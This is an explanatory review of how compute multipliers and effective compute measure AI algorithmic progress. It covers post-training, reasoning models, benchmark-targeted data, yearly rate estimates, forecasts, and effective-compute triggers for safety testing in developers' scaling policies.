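Developers can also raise task scores without changing a model's architecture or lowering its loss on ordinary text. They can choose pretraining text that resembles the tasks they care about. They can train the base model further (post-training), either by fine-tuning it on example answers or through reinforcement learning, which rewards correct solutions. They can also let the model reason at length before it answers, or give it tools such as a search engine.

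Most of these changes barely show up in pretraining loss. Suppose a base model solves a certain kind of mathematics problem in 10% of attempts, and reinforcement learning raises that to 80%. If the increase applies evenly to all correct solutions, each becomes eight times as likely. For a solution of 200 tokens, that lowers the loss by (ln 8)/200, or about 0.01 nats per token. If such solutions make up 1% of the held-out text, the average loss falls by 0.0001 nats. On model M's reference curve, this is equivalent to 0.15% more compute.

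Longer reasoning usually doesn't affect measured loss, because the model has to predict each token of a fixed text immediately. On a benchmark, the same model may write thousands of tokens of reasoning before it answers, or use a calculator for multiplication. Fine-tuning can even raise the loss on raw web pages.

Suppose post-training raises M's loss from 2.15 to 2.17 and its score on the reasoning test from 45% to 55%. M's loss-matched multiplier then falls from 2.0 to 1.5. Its multiplier on the reasoning test rises from 32 to about 320, if the reference recipe keeps gaining 10 points with each tenfold increase in compute.

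### Compute-equivalent gains in 2023

The December 2023 survey *AI capabilities can be significantly improved without expensive retraining* put many of these techniques on one scale, the compute-equivalent gain. For each technique, the reference recipe is the same kind of model without it. The survey used only published results, so most of its figures are lower bounds. For example, Toolformer, a model with 6.7 billion parameters that can use a calculator, a search engine and other tools, beat GPT-3 on mathematics questions. GPT-3 had used about 20 times as much training compute, so the gain is more than 20.

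| Technique | Large gains | Small gains | Added cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| Toolformer | over 20 on mathematics, facts and dates | none on translation | 0.1% of training compute |
| Retrieving similar text while predicting | 43 on WikiText-103 | almost none on LAMBADA | under 3.3% of training compute |
| Solved examples in the prompt | over 26 on SuperGLUE | about 2 on PIQA | 5 to 50 times the inference compute |
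| Step-by-step reasoning in the prompt | over 67 on joining letters from words | under 9 on some mathematics tests | 10 times the inference compute |
| InstructGPT (fine-tuning on human instructions and preferences) | over 3,900 on following instructions | none on many language benchmarks | 0.3% of training compute |

The gain from one technique can therefore range from nothing to a factor of thousands, depending on the benchmark. Some of the large figures also depend on which models were available for comparison. The factor of 43 for retrieval is the size ratio between the largest ordinary model in that experiment and the smallest one with retrieval. The smaller model performed better, so the true gain could be greater.

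Loss usually misses these gains, but retrieval is an exception. Looking up similar passages directly helps a model predict text, which is what WikiText-103 measures. But retrieval hardly improved prediction on Curation Corpus, another text dataset.

The method does not work when the unenhanced model cannot do the task at all. One research group gave GPT-4 web search and laboratory hardware, and the resulting system planned and carried out chemical syntheses. No amount of extra pretraining would let a language model without tools operate a robot. Davidson and colleagues gave no figure for such cases and were not highly confident in any single estimate. They also found smaller gains from step-by-step reasoning when they repeated the calculation with more recent models.

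### Reasoning models

In August 2025, Anson Ho and Arden Berg applied the idea to reasoning models in Epoch AI's *Quantifying the algorithmic improvement from reasoning models*. They used an S-shaped curve fitted to OpenAI's GPT models to estimate each reasoning model's implied compute, then divided it by the pretraining compute of the model's likely non-reasoning counterpart.

Measured by GPQA Diamond scores, o1 had about 9 times the effective compute of GPT-4o. Estimates from this test, MATH Level 5 and a mock AIME mathematics competition ranged from 1 to 100 times, with a central value of about 10. The reasoning models probably used less than 20% more training compute than their non-reasoning counterparts, so counting the extra compute would change these estimates little.

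The reference curve matters much more. Earlier versions of GPT-4o scored about 49% on GPQA Diamond, 21 points below o1-preview. At Epoch AI's cross-developer slope of 12 points per tenfold increase in compute, that gap corresponds to 56 times as much compute. The curve for OpenAI's models alone is probably steeper, partly because the larger GPT models also used better methods. Ho and Berg warn that ignoring those better methods could make their estimate of the gain from reasoning too low.

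They also compared Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Sonnet with Claude 3.7 Sonnet, assuming that the newer model is the older one plus reasoning training. Reasoning training and longer thinking at test time contributed about equally, so if the total gain were a factor of 10, each would account for a factor of roughly 3. The two effects aren't fully separated, because the newer model wrote two to three times as many tokens as the older one even without its extended thinking mode. Extended thinking increased its output by a further 10 to 20 times. A multiplier based on training compute includes none of this inference compute.

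Reasoning helped more on some tasks than on others. Claude 3.7 Sonnet's gain was four times as large on the mock AIME as on GPQA Diamond. About 10% of the benchmarks in Epoch AI's collection showed essentially no improvement, while scores on most of the others rose by more than five points. Gains were very small on GeoBench, which asks a model to guess where a photograph was taken, and on a test of writing fiction. OpenAI reportedly found little improvement from o1-preview in personal writing and editing.

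One likely reason is that developers can automatically check a mathematics answer and reward the model for it, which is much harder with a short story. This explanation is incomplete, because reasoning models also beat GPT-4.5 on AidanBench, a test of creative open-ended answers. GPT-4.5 had a reputation for good writing and probably used more training compute.

Measurements from 2026 suggest that the effect has lasted, but they do not give a new multiplier. According to Epoch AI, the best score on the Epoch Capabilities Index has risen by 14 points a year since the first reasoning models appeared, compared with 6 points a year for non-reasoning models. In April 2026, Epoch AI's *Have AI capabilities accelerated* found strong evidence of acceleration in three of four capability measures and attributed it to reasoning models. Neither comparison holds training compute fixed. Developers probably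 also put less effort into non-reasoning models than they once did, which would exaggerate the difference.

Training compute has also become harder to count. Epoch AI's *AI software progress* reports that GPT-5 used less training compute than GPT-4.5 because OpenAI focused on scaling up post-training of a smaller model. If post-training takes a growing share of the total, leaving it out will make the multiplier too large. Developers publish too little about their post-training compute for outsiders to correct for this reliably.

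### Pretraining data chosen to match benchmarks

Developers can also target benchmarks during pretraining. *Language Models Improve When Pretraining Data Matches Target Tasks* (2025), by researchers at Apple, tests how far this can go, using a three-step method called benchmark-targeted ranking (BETR).

1. Convert more than 14,000 benchmark questions and a sample of 10 million web documents into vectors, so that similar texts lie close together.
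2. Let each question rank the documents by similarity, and score each document by the best rank it receives from any question.
3. Train a simple classifier to recognise documents with high scores, apply it to the whole collection, and keep the top 10% of the text.

The questions came from the benchmarks' training sets. Using the test questions instead gave almost the same average, 62.4% against 62.3%, so the method does not depend on leaked answers.

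The team trained more than 500 models with between 6 × 10¹⁸ and 6 × 10²¹ FLOP. Because training losses on different texts are not comparable, it used model size and training tokens to predict loss on each benchmark's answers, then used that loss to predict accuracy. The relationship between answer loss and accuracy differed between datasets, so answer loss alone did not determine accuracy, and the team had to fit the relationship separately for each dataset.

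On ten common benchmarks, which the paper calls Core, BETR had a compute multiplier of 4.7 over unfiltered web text and 1.8 (2.1 in the abstract) over DCLM-Baseline, a strong existing filter. On another collection of web text, Nemotron-CC, the multipliers were 4.7 and 2.5. The table gives multipliers over unfiltered text for the first collection. For the third column, the team used BETR to target 39 other benchmarks instead of the ten in the table.

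| Benchmark | DCLM-Baseline | BETR, other benchmarks targeted | BETR, these benchmarks targeted |
|---|---|---|---|
| ARC-Easy | 10.2 | 13.5 | 17.9 |
| ARC-Challenge | 8.7 | 10.2 | 13.8 |
| PIQA | 1.0 | 0.5 | 9.7 |
| MMLU | 5.7 | 7.9 | 5.7 |
| SciQ | 3.2 | 5.7 | 5.3 |
| LAMBADA | 1.9 | 2.8 | 3.6 |
| HellaSwag | 1.2 | 0.7 | 3.1 |
| TriviaQA | 1.9 | 3.4 | 3.0 |
| WinoGrande | 1.7 | 1.5 | 1.9 |
| WebQuestions | 1.1 | 1.4 | 1.3 |
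| Average score | 2.6 | 3.1 | 4.7 |

PIQA, a test of everyday physical knowledge, has a multiplier of 9.7 when the data is selected to target PIQA and 0.5 when it is selected to target other benchmarks. The architecture, training method and source of the web text are the same in both cases. On science benchmarks such as ARC-Easy, however, both choices of target give large gains.

Targeting the ten benchmarks led to lower scores on other benchmarks than using DCLM-Baseline. The team trained models with about 7 billion parameters on 1.4 trillion tokens and tested them on the 39 other benchmarks. The model that targeted the ten averaged 44.2%, the same as the model trained on unfiltered text, while DCLM-Baseline reached 46.3%. On the symbolic problems among the 39, it scored 20.8%, against 22.5% with no filtering. Its multiplier was therefore about 1 on the untargeted benchmarks overall and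 less than 1 on symbolic problems. With the Nemotron-CC collection, it beat unfiltered text on the 39 benchmarks but still trailed DCLM-Baseline.

Targeting a single benchmark hurt performance elsewhere more. In a shorter training run, the model trained on text filtered only for HellaSwag scored 61.5% on it, compared with 56.1% with unfiltered text. But it scored only 15.6% on TriviaQA, compared with 33.7% with unfiltered text.

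The best amount of filtering also depends on training compute. On Nemotron-CC, keeping the top 3% of the text worked best at 10²⁰ FLOP, and the team projects that keeping 30% would be best at 10²³ FLOP. A multiplier for narrowly selected data may therefore shrink in larger training runs. These runs might also run out of selected text, since the top 10% of Nemotron-CC is only 630 billion tokens.

### Giving every model the same practice

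Developers have always used benchmark results to guide their choices, and many now include question-and-answer data in pretraining. In *Training on the Test Task Confounds Evaluation and Emergence*, Dominguez-Olmedo, Dorner and Hardt (2025) asked how much of newer models' advantage comes from these practices. Training on the test task differs from contamination because the training data contains the same kind of question as the test, but not the test questions themselves.

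The team compared 56 base models with 70 million to 70 billion parameters, and divided them into those trained before and after November 2023. It described accuracy A by

A = r + α × max(0, log C − c) + θ × N

Here r is the accuracy of guessing and C is training compute. Accuracy starts to rise once log C passes c, at rate α. N is 1 for newer models and 0 for older ones, so θ is the newer models' average lead at equal compute. That lead was 7.3 points on MMLU and 19.1 on GSM8K.

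The team then fine-tuned every model on the same data, which was about 100,000 multiple-choice questions from other benchmarks for the MMLU test and about 600,000 mathematics problems for GSM8K. The newer models' lead fell to 0.5 points on both tests, or 7% of the original lead on MMLU and 3% on GSM8K. Neither difference was statistically significant. If MMLU scores rose by 20 points with each tenfold increase in compute, as scores on M's knowledge test do, the newer models' multiplier would drop from 2.3 to 1.06.

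Fine-tuning only the older models raised their scores by 8.6 points on MMLU and 22.3 points on GSM8K, slightly more than the newer models' original advantage.

Much of the effect on MMLU came from the format of the questions. ARC-Challenge and HellaSwag are usually scored by comparing the probabilities a model gives to the text of each answer. Scored this way, newer and older models differed by about a point or less. When the team listed the options and asked the model to pick one, as MMLU does, the newer models led by 12.0 and 11.4 points. Changing MMLU to the probability format removed most of the newer models' lead there, so they were better at multiple-choice questions but did not necessarily know more.

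A newer model can reflect some progress even if it only matches the scores of an older model trained with the same compute. Newer models are often smaller and trained on more data than is optimal for their training compute. Dominguez-Olmedo and colleagues found that Llama 3 8B closely matched Llama 2 70B with similar training compute. Such a model should do worse than a compute-optimal one, so the match suggests that something else in the training recipe improved.

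### GPT-3, gpt-oss-20b and the teacher's compute

Several of these effects can combine in one number, as in the earlier comparison of GPT-3 with gpt-oss-20b on MMLU at equal training compute. Epoch AI converts gpt-oss-20b's higher score into an efficiency gain of 2 to 5 times a year, which compounds to a multiplier of roughly 40 to 4,000 over the five years between the two models.

Training on multiple-choice questions can also raise MMLU scores substantially. The Pythia models, whose training text contained little question-and-answer material, scored no better than chance until they were fine-tuned on the common data. They then followed the same trend as Llama 2 and Qwen 1.5. GPT-3 dates from 2020 and probably had little such training either, so its MMLU score may understate its knowledge. OpenAI also trained gpt-oss-20b, but not GPT-3, to reason before answering. The 40-to-4,000 range includes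 the effects of these differences as well as any improvement in pretraining.

A comparison of training compute can also leave out part of the cost. If a developer trains a model on text written by a larger model, the full account is

total compute = student's training + teacher's text generation + share of teacher's training

Generating text takes about 2 FLOP per parameter for each token. Suppose a teacher model with 100 billion parameters, trained with 10²⁴ FLOP, generated 20 billion of M's training tokens, which took 4 × 10²¹ FLOP. Adding this to M's training compute lowers M's multiplier on the reasoning test from 32 to 23. Also adding all of the teacher's training compute lowers it to 0.3.

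The right total depends on the question. A developer that already owns the teacher needs only the first two amounts of compute. Someone estimating how soon a laboratory could reach the same performance without access to a stronger model should also include the teacher's training compute. If one teacher serves many students, each student's total might include only a fraction of that compute. For DistilBERT, including all of BERT's training compute brings the total to 103% of BERT's own, for 97% of its capabilities, so distillation saves no compute by this measure.

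Davidson and colleagues' survey gives a gain of about 10 for fine-tuning a small model on a larger model's explanations. It lists a one-time cost of 2.5%, which covers the fine-tuning but not the training of the larger model.

Distillation can also distort the baseline. DeepSeek trained V3 partly on the outputs of an early version of R1, its reasoning model, and later built the released R1 on V3. Comparing R1 with V3 as a non-reasoning baseline would therefore understate the gain from reasoning, because V3 already had some of that gain.

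The comparison does not cover whether OpenAI used a larger model's outputs to train gpt-oss-20b. Epoch AI finds it plausible that better data, including synthetic text and distillation, accounts for most of the recent efficiency gains, an argument it credits to Beren Millidge. But it is unsure whether this explanation fits the numbers, because some studies that try to exclude distilled models still find very fast progress.

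### Real capability or test preparation

The best evidence that these gains are confined to what is tested comes from fine-tuning older and newer models on the same data. If an older model can catch up after fine-tuning on 600,000 problems, its low score did not reflect a shortage of pretraining. The team trained on the 200 million tokens of mathematics data three times, which adds only 0.03% to the training of a model pretrained on 2 trillion tokens. An estimate that the old recipe needs several times its compute budget to catch up is therefore correct only if that recipe excludes this small extra step.

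The improvement is still real, because the fine-tuned models could solve more mathematics problems than before, but it took much less compute than the multiplier suggests. Much of the disagreement is about whether the reference recipe should include post-training. Anyone reporting a multiplier needs to state whether it does, just as they state the architecture.

Other results suggest that some gains carry over to benchmarks nobody targeted. When BETR selected data to match the 39 other benchmarks, its compute multiplier on the ten common ones was still 3.1, compared with 2.6 for DCLM-Baseline. Performance on the ten stayed flat as the number of targets rose from one to five, then improved steadily with more targets. Reasoning training also raised scores on most of the benchmarks that Epoch AI examined, although benchmarks tend to have short, checkable answers, which suit reasoning models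 best.

A forum comment titled *I believe open data pretty strongly contradicts your claims* argues for large efficiency gains, citing a multiplier of more than 10 on HellaSwag from a comparison of model families that used neither distillation nor synthetic data. Those models could still have been trained on targeted data. In the BETR experiments, the HellaSwag multiplier ranged from 0.7 to 3.1 depending only on which web pages the team kept. The multiplier in the comment could include a similar effect, even if the developers never set out to target the benchmark.

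Epoch AI thinks training for benchmarks should make people only slightly more sceptical of fast progress, because models generalize to some extent. Tasks that developers have had little reason to target offer a better check than another mathematics exam. GeoBench and the fiction test are the closest examples here, and reasoning models gained very little on either. But GeoBench also depends on how well a model interprets images, so a flat score does not prove that the gains in reasoning are narrow.

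## Estimates of yearly progress under each definition

The yearly rate of progress, r, is the factor by which the training compute needed for a given performance falls each year. A result that takes C operations today will take C / rᵗ after t years. Published central estimates of r run from about 2 to 20, and the differences compound. At a rate of 3, the compute needed falls 27-fold in three years, so a result that takes 10²⁵ FLOP today would take 3.7 × 10²³ FLOP. At a rate of 16, it falls about 4,100-fold over the same period, and the result would take 2.4 × 10²¹ FLOP, a quarter of what model M used.

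Ho et al. (2024) matched language models by loss, while Ho et al. (2025) used the capability index. *Forecasting AI Time Horizon Under Compute Slowdowns* (Whitfill, Snodin and Becker, 2025) used the time horizon, a measure from METR, an organisation that tests AI models. A model's 50% time horizon is the time a person would need to do tasks that the model completes half the time. Scher (2025), whose estimate Epoch AI includes in its review of the evidence, used the Artificial Analysis Intelligence Index, an average of ten benchmarks.

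The table adds two figures from 2026: the rate implied by Gundlach and colleagues' latest total of 3,360-fold between 2012 and 2023, and a personal guess by Anson Ho, first author of both Ho papers. Intervals are 95% unless marked otherwise.

| Estimate | Yardstick | Data | Method | Yearly rate | Interval |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ho and colleagues, 2024 | Loss on WikiText and Penn Treebank | 231 models, 2012–2023 | Statistical fit | 2.7 | 1.8–6.3 |
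| Gundlach and colleagues, 2026 | Loss on C4 | Small training runs, extrapolated | Experiment | 2.1 | 1.8–2.6 (range of assumptions) |
| Ho and colleagues, 2025, main approach | Capability index | Models up to 2025, without distilled ones | Statistical fit, slope from model families | 6 | 1–50 (across families) |
| The same, alternative slope | Capability index | Models with compute estimates | Statistical fit, slope from all models | 2.7 | 1.1–6.5 |
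| The same, direct comparison | Capability index | Models of similar capability | Trend at fixed capability | 10 | 2–400 (range) |
| Whitfill and colleagues, 2025 | 50% time horizon | METR's models, 2019–2025 | Statistical fit | 3.5 | 2–37 |
| Scher, 2025 | Artificial Analysis index | Models from 2023–2025 | Trend at fixed scores | 16 (median) | |
| Scher's overall guess | | | Judgement | 20 | 2–200 (80%) |
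| Anson Ho's guess, 2026 | | | Judgement | 10 | 2–50 (80%) |

### How the loss-matched rate is calculated

Ho and colleagues' 2024 study fitted the losses of its 231 models to a scaling law in which efficiency grows with the calendar:

L = A / N_eff^α + B / D_eff^β

N_eff = N × e^(at) and D_eff = D × e^(bt)

N and D are again parameters and training tokens, t is the number of years since a reference date, and a and b are the yearly growth rates of parameter efficiency and data efficiency. Compute is proportional to N × D, so compute efficiency grows at the yearly rate a + b, and the compute needed for a given loss halves every ln 2 / (a + b) years. The fit gave a halving time of 8.4 months, which means compute efficiency grows 2.7-fold a year. Epoch AI rounds this to three.

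The team compared about 90 versions of this formula. It left out the loss floor, which could not be estimated reliably from the data, and found that this hardly changed the result. Combining the ten versions that best predicted held-out models gave a similar halving time of 7.8 months, but the interval widened to between 1.5 and 17.6 months, equivalent to yearly progress of between 1.6-fold and 256-fold. Epoch AI's recalculation with updated data gives 1.5-fold to 64-fold.

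According to *Challenges around definitions of algorithmic progress* (2024), a fit of this kind in effect averages over performance thresholds instead of requiring a choice of one, but it needs a lot of data and assumes a scaling law that is unlikely to be exactly right. It also cannot separate better training data from better use of the same data, and it does not cover post-training.

### How the task-matched rates are calculated

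The main index estimate divides the yearly gain in a model's quality term, 0.297 capability units, by the gain from compute, k = 0.168. The exponential of this ratio gives a yearly rate of about 6. Most of the uncertainty comes from k. Taking k from each LLaMA generation's own slope gives rates of 5, 4 and 20, and taking it from the slope across all models gives 2.7.

The estimate also depends on which models are used. Ho and colleagues obtained a rate of 6 from the most capable models of their time. When they tracked the models with the best quality term, regardless of size, the rate was 9. Epoch AI's review also lists a rate of 20 from an "OLS" version of the analysis. That figure does not match the paper's regression across all models, so it presumably refers to a different calculation.

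Whitfill and colleagues worked with growth rates in logarithms:

growth of efficiency = (growth of time horizon) / s − growth of training compute

When compute rises by 1%, the time horizon lengthens by s percent. The value of s estimated from the Llama 3.1 and Qwen 2.5 model families is 0.454, so ten times the compute makes the horizon about 2.8 times longer. If horizons double every seven months, as METR found for 2019 to 2025, effective compute must grow about 14-fold a year. With the published efficiency gain of 3.5-fold a year, training compute must grow about 3.9-fold a year.

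This estimate includes post-training, but it is partly indirect. The team inferred the Qwen models' horizons from benchmark scores and measured the Llama models' horizons less carefully than METR usually does. The team also replaced each model's compute with the smallest amount that would give the same loss under the Chinchilla formula, so this task-matched estimate includes a loss-matched correction.

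Scher's method is simpler. For each of several score levels, Scher tracks the least compute used so far to reach that score and fits a line to the logarithm of that compute over time. Each line has only a handful of points. One score level gave a rate of 30,000-fold a year, so the median is a better summary than the mean.

Anson Ho's guess of tenfold a year is meant to cover all training compute, including post-training, and he says his guess might change from day to day. The only yearly figure for post-training alone in Epoch AI's review is an informal estimate of threefold from Anthropic, which gave no reasoning for it.

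### Does the yardstick explain the gap?

The two loss-matched rates are 2.1 and 2.7, and most of the task-matched rates are higher. This is expected, because post-training and targeted data raise scores more than they lower loss. But the studies differ in so many other ways that the table can't show how much of the gap comes from the difference in definition.

The capability index alone gives yearly rates from 2.7 to 20, depending on the slope. The lowest equals the loss-matched rate from 2024.

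Two task-matched estimates can also disagree when their slopes are nearly the same. Ho and colleagues (2025) found that the logarithm of the time horizon rises by 3.69 for each unit of capability, which converts Whitfill and colleagues' slope of 0.454 to a k of 0.123, close to the LLaMA 3.1 figure of 0.12. With that slope, the index gives 20-fold progress a year and the time horizon gives 3.5-fold. Much of the difference comes from how fast capability appears to have grown. The index's trend of 0.55 units a year would mean that horizons doubled about every four months, compared with every seven months in METR's longer series.

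The period measured may affect the estimate more than anything else. The 2025 paper found that progress in the most capable models sped up in April 2024, from 0.35 to 0.69 capability units a year. Efficiency accounts for about 0.30 of the overall 0.55 units a year, which leaves 0.25 for growth in compute, or about 4.5-fold a year. If compute contributed the same amount before and after April 2024, the efficiency gain rose from 0.10 to 0.44 units a year. With the same capability scale and slope (k = 0.168) for both periods, that is a rise from 1.8-fold to 13-fold a year.

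This calculation is only illustrative. The change of pace fell just short of the doubling the team had set as its threshold for an acceleration, and the method detected an acceleration in 38% of simulations that had none. Still, the 2024 loss study ends in 2023 and Scher's data begin that year, so a real acceleration would make their results differ even if both had used loss.

The effect of post-training is hard to separate from that of the time period, because every model that advanced the index's frontier after October 2024 was a reasoning model. The effect of distillation is easier to check, at least roughly. When Ho and colleagues added the known distilled models back to their data, the yearly rate was about 5 instead of 6.

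A clean comparison would measure loss and task performance on the same models and convert both with the same reference recipe. For each model, the useful quantity is

task-matched effective compute / loss-matched effective compute

The compute a developer used cancels out of this ratio, so errors in estimating it wouldn't affect the result. If the ratio doubled each year, the yearly growth factor for task-matched progress would be twice that for loss-matched progress in that sample. The models would need to come from several years, with both base and post-trained versions available, so that researchers could measure how much of the growth comes from post-training. The held-out text would have to be new to all the models, and the set of tasks would have to stay fixed. The reference recipe would need runs large enough to avoid long extrapolations, which would be expensive. For closed models,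 developers would also have to report the loss. None of the studies in the table gives both figures for the same models.

### Differences between laboratories

Whitfill (2025), in *Note on Selection Bias in Observational Estimates of Algorithmic Progress*, shows how the 2024 fit's assumption of equally good software at every laboratory can bias the rate in either direction. Suppose for simplicity that only the amount of training data limits the loss. Then

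ln L = constant − β × (ln D + ε) − β_year × t

where β is the effect of more data, β_year is the yearly improvement, and ε is how far a laboratory's software is ahead of the average for its time. The rate of progress is β_year / β. Nobody observes ε, so the fit leaves it out.

The omission does not bias the estimate if ε is unrelated to the amount of data. But laboratories choose their budgets knowing how good their methods are, and one with better software may be able to lead the field with less data. Larger datasets then seem less useful than they are, so β comes out too low and the rate too high. If the laboratories with the most data also have the best software, the biases are reversed.

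Whitfill offers one piece of evidence that the published rate is too high. β is about 0.37 in controlled experiments but about 0.04 in the 2024 fit, and the lower value would overstate the growth rate by a factor of nine. If the same correction applied to compute as a whole, progress would fall from 2.7-fold to 1.1-fold a year. He calls this a first-pass argument because the two estimates of β could differ for many other reasons. The 2024 paper attributes the difference to the scale of the models in its dataset.

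He also simulated the problem using the real dataset sizes and dates, with a true rate of 45% a year. The fit gave 93% when ε and the logarithm of dataset size had a correlation of −0.5, and 16.5% when the correlation was +0.5. The size of the error depends on how much laboratories differ, which he had to assume.

In Epoch AI's review, Anson Ho agrees that the assumption of equal software is clearly false and calls the objection potentially devastating. He still thinks severalfold progress per year is likely, because different methods produce estimates in that range, AI companies have reported similar figures, and individual comparisons, such as gpt-oss-20b with GPT-3, also support it.

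The agreement is weaker evidence than it seems, because most of these methods rely on released models and could share the same bias. Estimates that measure the effect of compute within a model family are less exposed to it, because those models share a recipe. The main index estimate does this, as does the time-horizon estimate, which Whitfill co-wrote three months after his note. Both still compare leading models from different laboratories over time. Gundlach and colleagues' experiments avoid this selection problem and give an estimate of 2.1-fold, well above 1.1, but they rely on a long extrapolation. Whitfill suggests running more such experiments, or finding events that changed laboratories' compute but not the quality of their software.

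### Whether yearly gains multiply

Forecasters multiply yearly rates to get a total over several years. This can overstate progress when each year's gains are in a different area, as an analogy from online discussion of these estimates shows. Suppose a farm grows equal amounts of apples, oranges and pears. It then grows ten times as many apples one year, ten times as many oranges the next, and ten times as many pears the year after. Its total harvest is ten times larger after three years, not the thousand times larger that multiplying the yearly rates would give.

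Suppose that one year's improvements cut the compute needed for factual questions tenfold, the next year's do the same for mathematics, and the third year's for programming. After three years, each task has a multiplier of 10. An analyst who measured each year's progress only on the task that improved would multiply the three gains and report a total of 1,000. On a fixed, equally weighted set of the three tasks, with scores that respond equally to compute, each year would show a gain of about 2.2-fold, giving the correct total of 10.

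This mistake is easy to make with benchmarks, because they saturate within a few years and researchers replace them with tests of whatever models are learning next. Linking old and new tests, as the capability index does, solves the problem only if the tests all measure the same underlying ability.

Some gains may also disappear as models grow, such as those from particular tokenizers or training settings (Ho et al., 2024). The transformer and the Chinchilla correction, however, have stayed useful over many orders of magnitude of compute.

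Gains over longer periods give some reason to doubt these yearly rates. Extrapolating the 2024 rate implies a gain of about 22,000-fold between 2014 and 2023, but the team found no direct example in its data of even a 10,000-fold gain. This is unsurprising, since early researchers probably never trained the enormous models needed for the comparison. Epoch AI makes a similar check with GPT-2 and DeepSeek-V3, released almost six years apart. Progress of tenfold a year would make DeepSeek-V3 about a million times more efficient, which is hard to believe given the differences between their algorithms. Better data and scale dependence may explain some of the difference in efficiency.

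### Forecasts in units of effective compute

Several forecasts of AI progress nevertheless use effective compute as their basic unit. *GATE* (2025), which presents an economic model of AI automation, interprets the evidence as showing that compute requirements halve about once a year, but acknowledges that effective compute leaves out many important features of algorithmic progress.

Whitfill and colleagues also assume that the time horizon depends only on effective compute, but their forecast does not need a separate rate of efficiency growth because they assume that better algorithms come from experiments, which need compute. Horizon growth is then proportional to growth in total research compute, and they estimate the ratio from OpenAI's past. Under OpenAI's spending projections, models would reach a one-month horizon at 50% reliability in 2033, compared with 2029 if the old trend continued.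 The forecast assumes no feedback loop in which AI researchers speed up progress without more compute.

A forecast of what AI systems will be able to do needs a further step, from effective compute to ability. Redwood Research's *What does 10x-ing effective compute get you?* attempts this for the first year after AI systems fully automate AI research. The AI safety organisation's post puts the median at six tenfold increases, a factor of a million, in that year. It suggests that each tenfold increase could buy all of the following at once:

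- three times as many copies of the system
- 1.25 times the speed
- an improvement of about 1.2 standard deviations on the scale of ability among human professionals

Six such steps give about 700 times as many copies, nearly four times the speed, and an improvement of 7.2 standard deviations. The post assumes that the systems start slightly below the best human experts, so they end up about six standard deviations above the human range. In the post's more cautious version, each step improves a system's rank among professionals 20-fold.

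The figure of 1.2 comes partly from exams that both GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 took. GPT-4 scored 0.5 standard deviations higher on the SAT, 1.2 higher on the LSAT and 1.4 higher on the verbal part of the GRE, with 10 to 30 times the effective compute by the post's guess. At the geometric midpoint of that range, a tenfold increase in effective compute is worth 0.4 standard deviations on the SAT and 1.1 on the verbal GRE. Over six such increases, the totals would be 2.4 and 6.7. Other comparisons give higher values per tenfold increase, from 2 to 4 for the Go program AlphaGo Zero and from 2 to 6 for human brain size and IQ. Redwood Research describes the post as more speculative than usual and says the figure has huge error bars.

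The choice of measure adds another source of error, because the yearly growth in effective compute and the ability gained per tenfold increase can be safely combined only if both come from the same measure. The post's estimate of six tenfold steps matches about five years of progress at the current pace, which it takes to be 15-fold a year from compute and software together. If compute grows 4.5-fold a year, that leaves 3.3-fold for software, close to the loss-matched rates. Using Scher's 16-fold rate for software instead would give 72-fold a year overall, or 9.3 tenfold steps in five years. At 1.2 standard deviations per step, the gain would be 11 standard deviations instead of about 7. But the five years of progress are the same in both cases. If past models gained more effective compute than the post assumed, each tenfold increase must have raised ability by less, so the 1.2 has to be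 lowered too.

Redwood Research also describes a way to avoid the unit by extrapolating ability directly over years of progress. In its example, AI systems take two years to go from the level of a median employee at an AI company to that of its best few researchers, a gap of about three standard deviations. Five years at the same pace would add 7.5 standard deviations. The method still assumes that ability keeps rising smoothly beyond the human range, and the data it needs will exist only once AI systems have passed through that range.

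## Effective compute as a trigger in developers' safety policies

Some AI developers have used effective compute to decide when a new model needs a full set of safety tests. Testers look for dangerous capabilities, such as the ability to help someone build a biological weapon, and the work is slow, partly because they may have to fine-tune the model first. A developer can't repeat it after every small improvement. It can instead promise to test whenever a model's effective compute exceeds that of the last tested model by a set factor k:

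C_eff(new model) / C_eff(last tested model) ≥ k

The choice of measure alone can determine whether a model reaches k. Suppose the last tested model followed the reference recipe with 10²² FLOP, and the next model, M, used the same amount. The table compares M's multipliers from the earlier examples with OpenAI's threshold of k = 2 and Anthropic's of k = 4.

| Yardstick | M relative to the last tested model | Test at k = 2? | Test at k = 4? |
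|---|---|---|---|
| Training compute alone | 1.0 | no | no |
| Knowledge test | 1.6 | no | no |
| Pretraining loss | 2.02 | yes, barely | no |
| Equal-weight average of both tests | 4.3 | yes | yes |
| Reasoning test | 32 | yes | yes |

If a developer measured M's loss just 0.01 nats too high, the loss-matched figure would fall to about 1.7, and M would also go untested at k = 2.

### Anthropic's policy from 2023 to 2026

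In the first version of its Responsible Scaling Policy, Anthropic (2023) sorted models into AI Safety Levels, with stricter security and deployment rules at each higher level. Anthropic promised to test for the next level's capabilities after every fourfold increase in effective compute, even in the middle of a training run, and every three months to catch improvements in fine-tuning and tools. If a model showed warning signs before the next level's security measures were ready, Anthropic would pause training.

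A model could become dangerous between two tests, so Anthropic aimed to design tests that would give a warning while a model's effective compute was still a factor of 6 below the level of concern. In the worst case, a model falls just short of triggering a warning at one test, and the next test comes after a fourfold increase in effective compute. Effective compute can then grow by another factor of 1.5 (6/4) while the tests run before the model reaches the level of concern.

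This safety margin is reliable only if danger rises with the measure used to calculate effective compute. If the danger from M follows its reasoning score, M has 32 times the effective compute of the last tested model, far more than the buffer of 6 allows. A trigger based on loss would not have required a test, so only the three-month rule would have led to one.

Anthropic defined effective compute as roughly the compute a model would have needed without any improvements in pretraining or fine-tuning techniques. It planned to measure this by tracking how capabilities scale, and its only example of a measure was cross-entropy loss on a test set. That example doesn't match the definition well, because better fine-tuning should raise effective compute as defined but barely changes the loss.

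The second version of Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2024) switched to measuring effective compute by task performance. It required a full assessment if a model was "notably more capable" than the last model to receive one. "Notably more capable" meant either a fourfold increase in effective compute on automated tests in risk-relevant domains, or six months of accumulated improvements in fine-tuning and other ways of drawing out a model's abilities. A pretrained model had a K-fold increase in effective compute if its improvement on relevant tasks matched what K times the baseline's training compute would have produced.

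Anthropic planned to track effective compute during pretraining on a weighted collection of datasets in areas such as coding and science. It gave no weights and did not specify whether it would measure loss or accuracy. It called the method an open research question and said it might replace effective compute with a similar metric.

This calculation excluded post-training, which Anthropic counted in calendar time because it had no metric for its effect. Anthropic had lengthened the testing interval from three months to six after finding that frequent testing left teams too little time to test thoroughly. It also dropped the sixfold buffer because the science of evaluation was not mature enough for it to determine how large a buffer should be.

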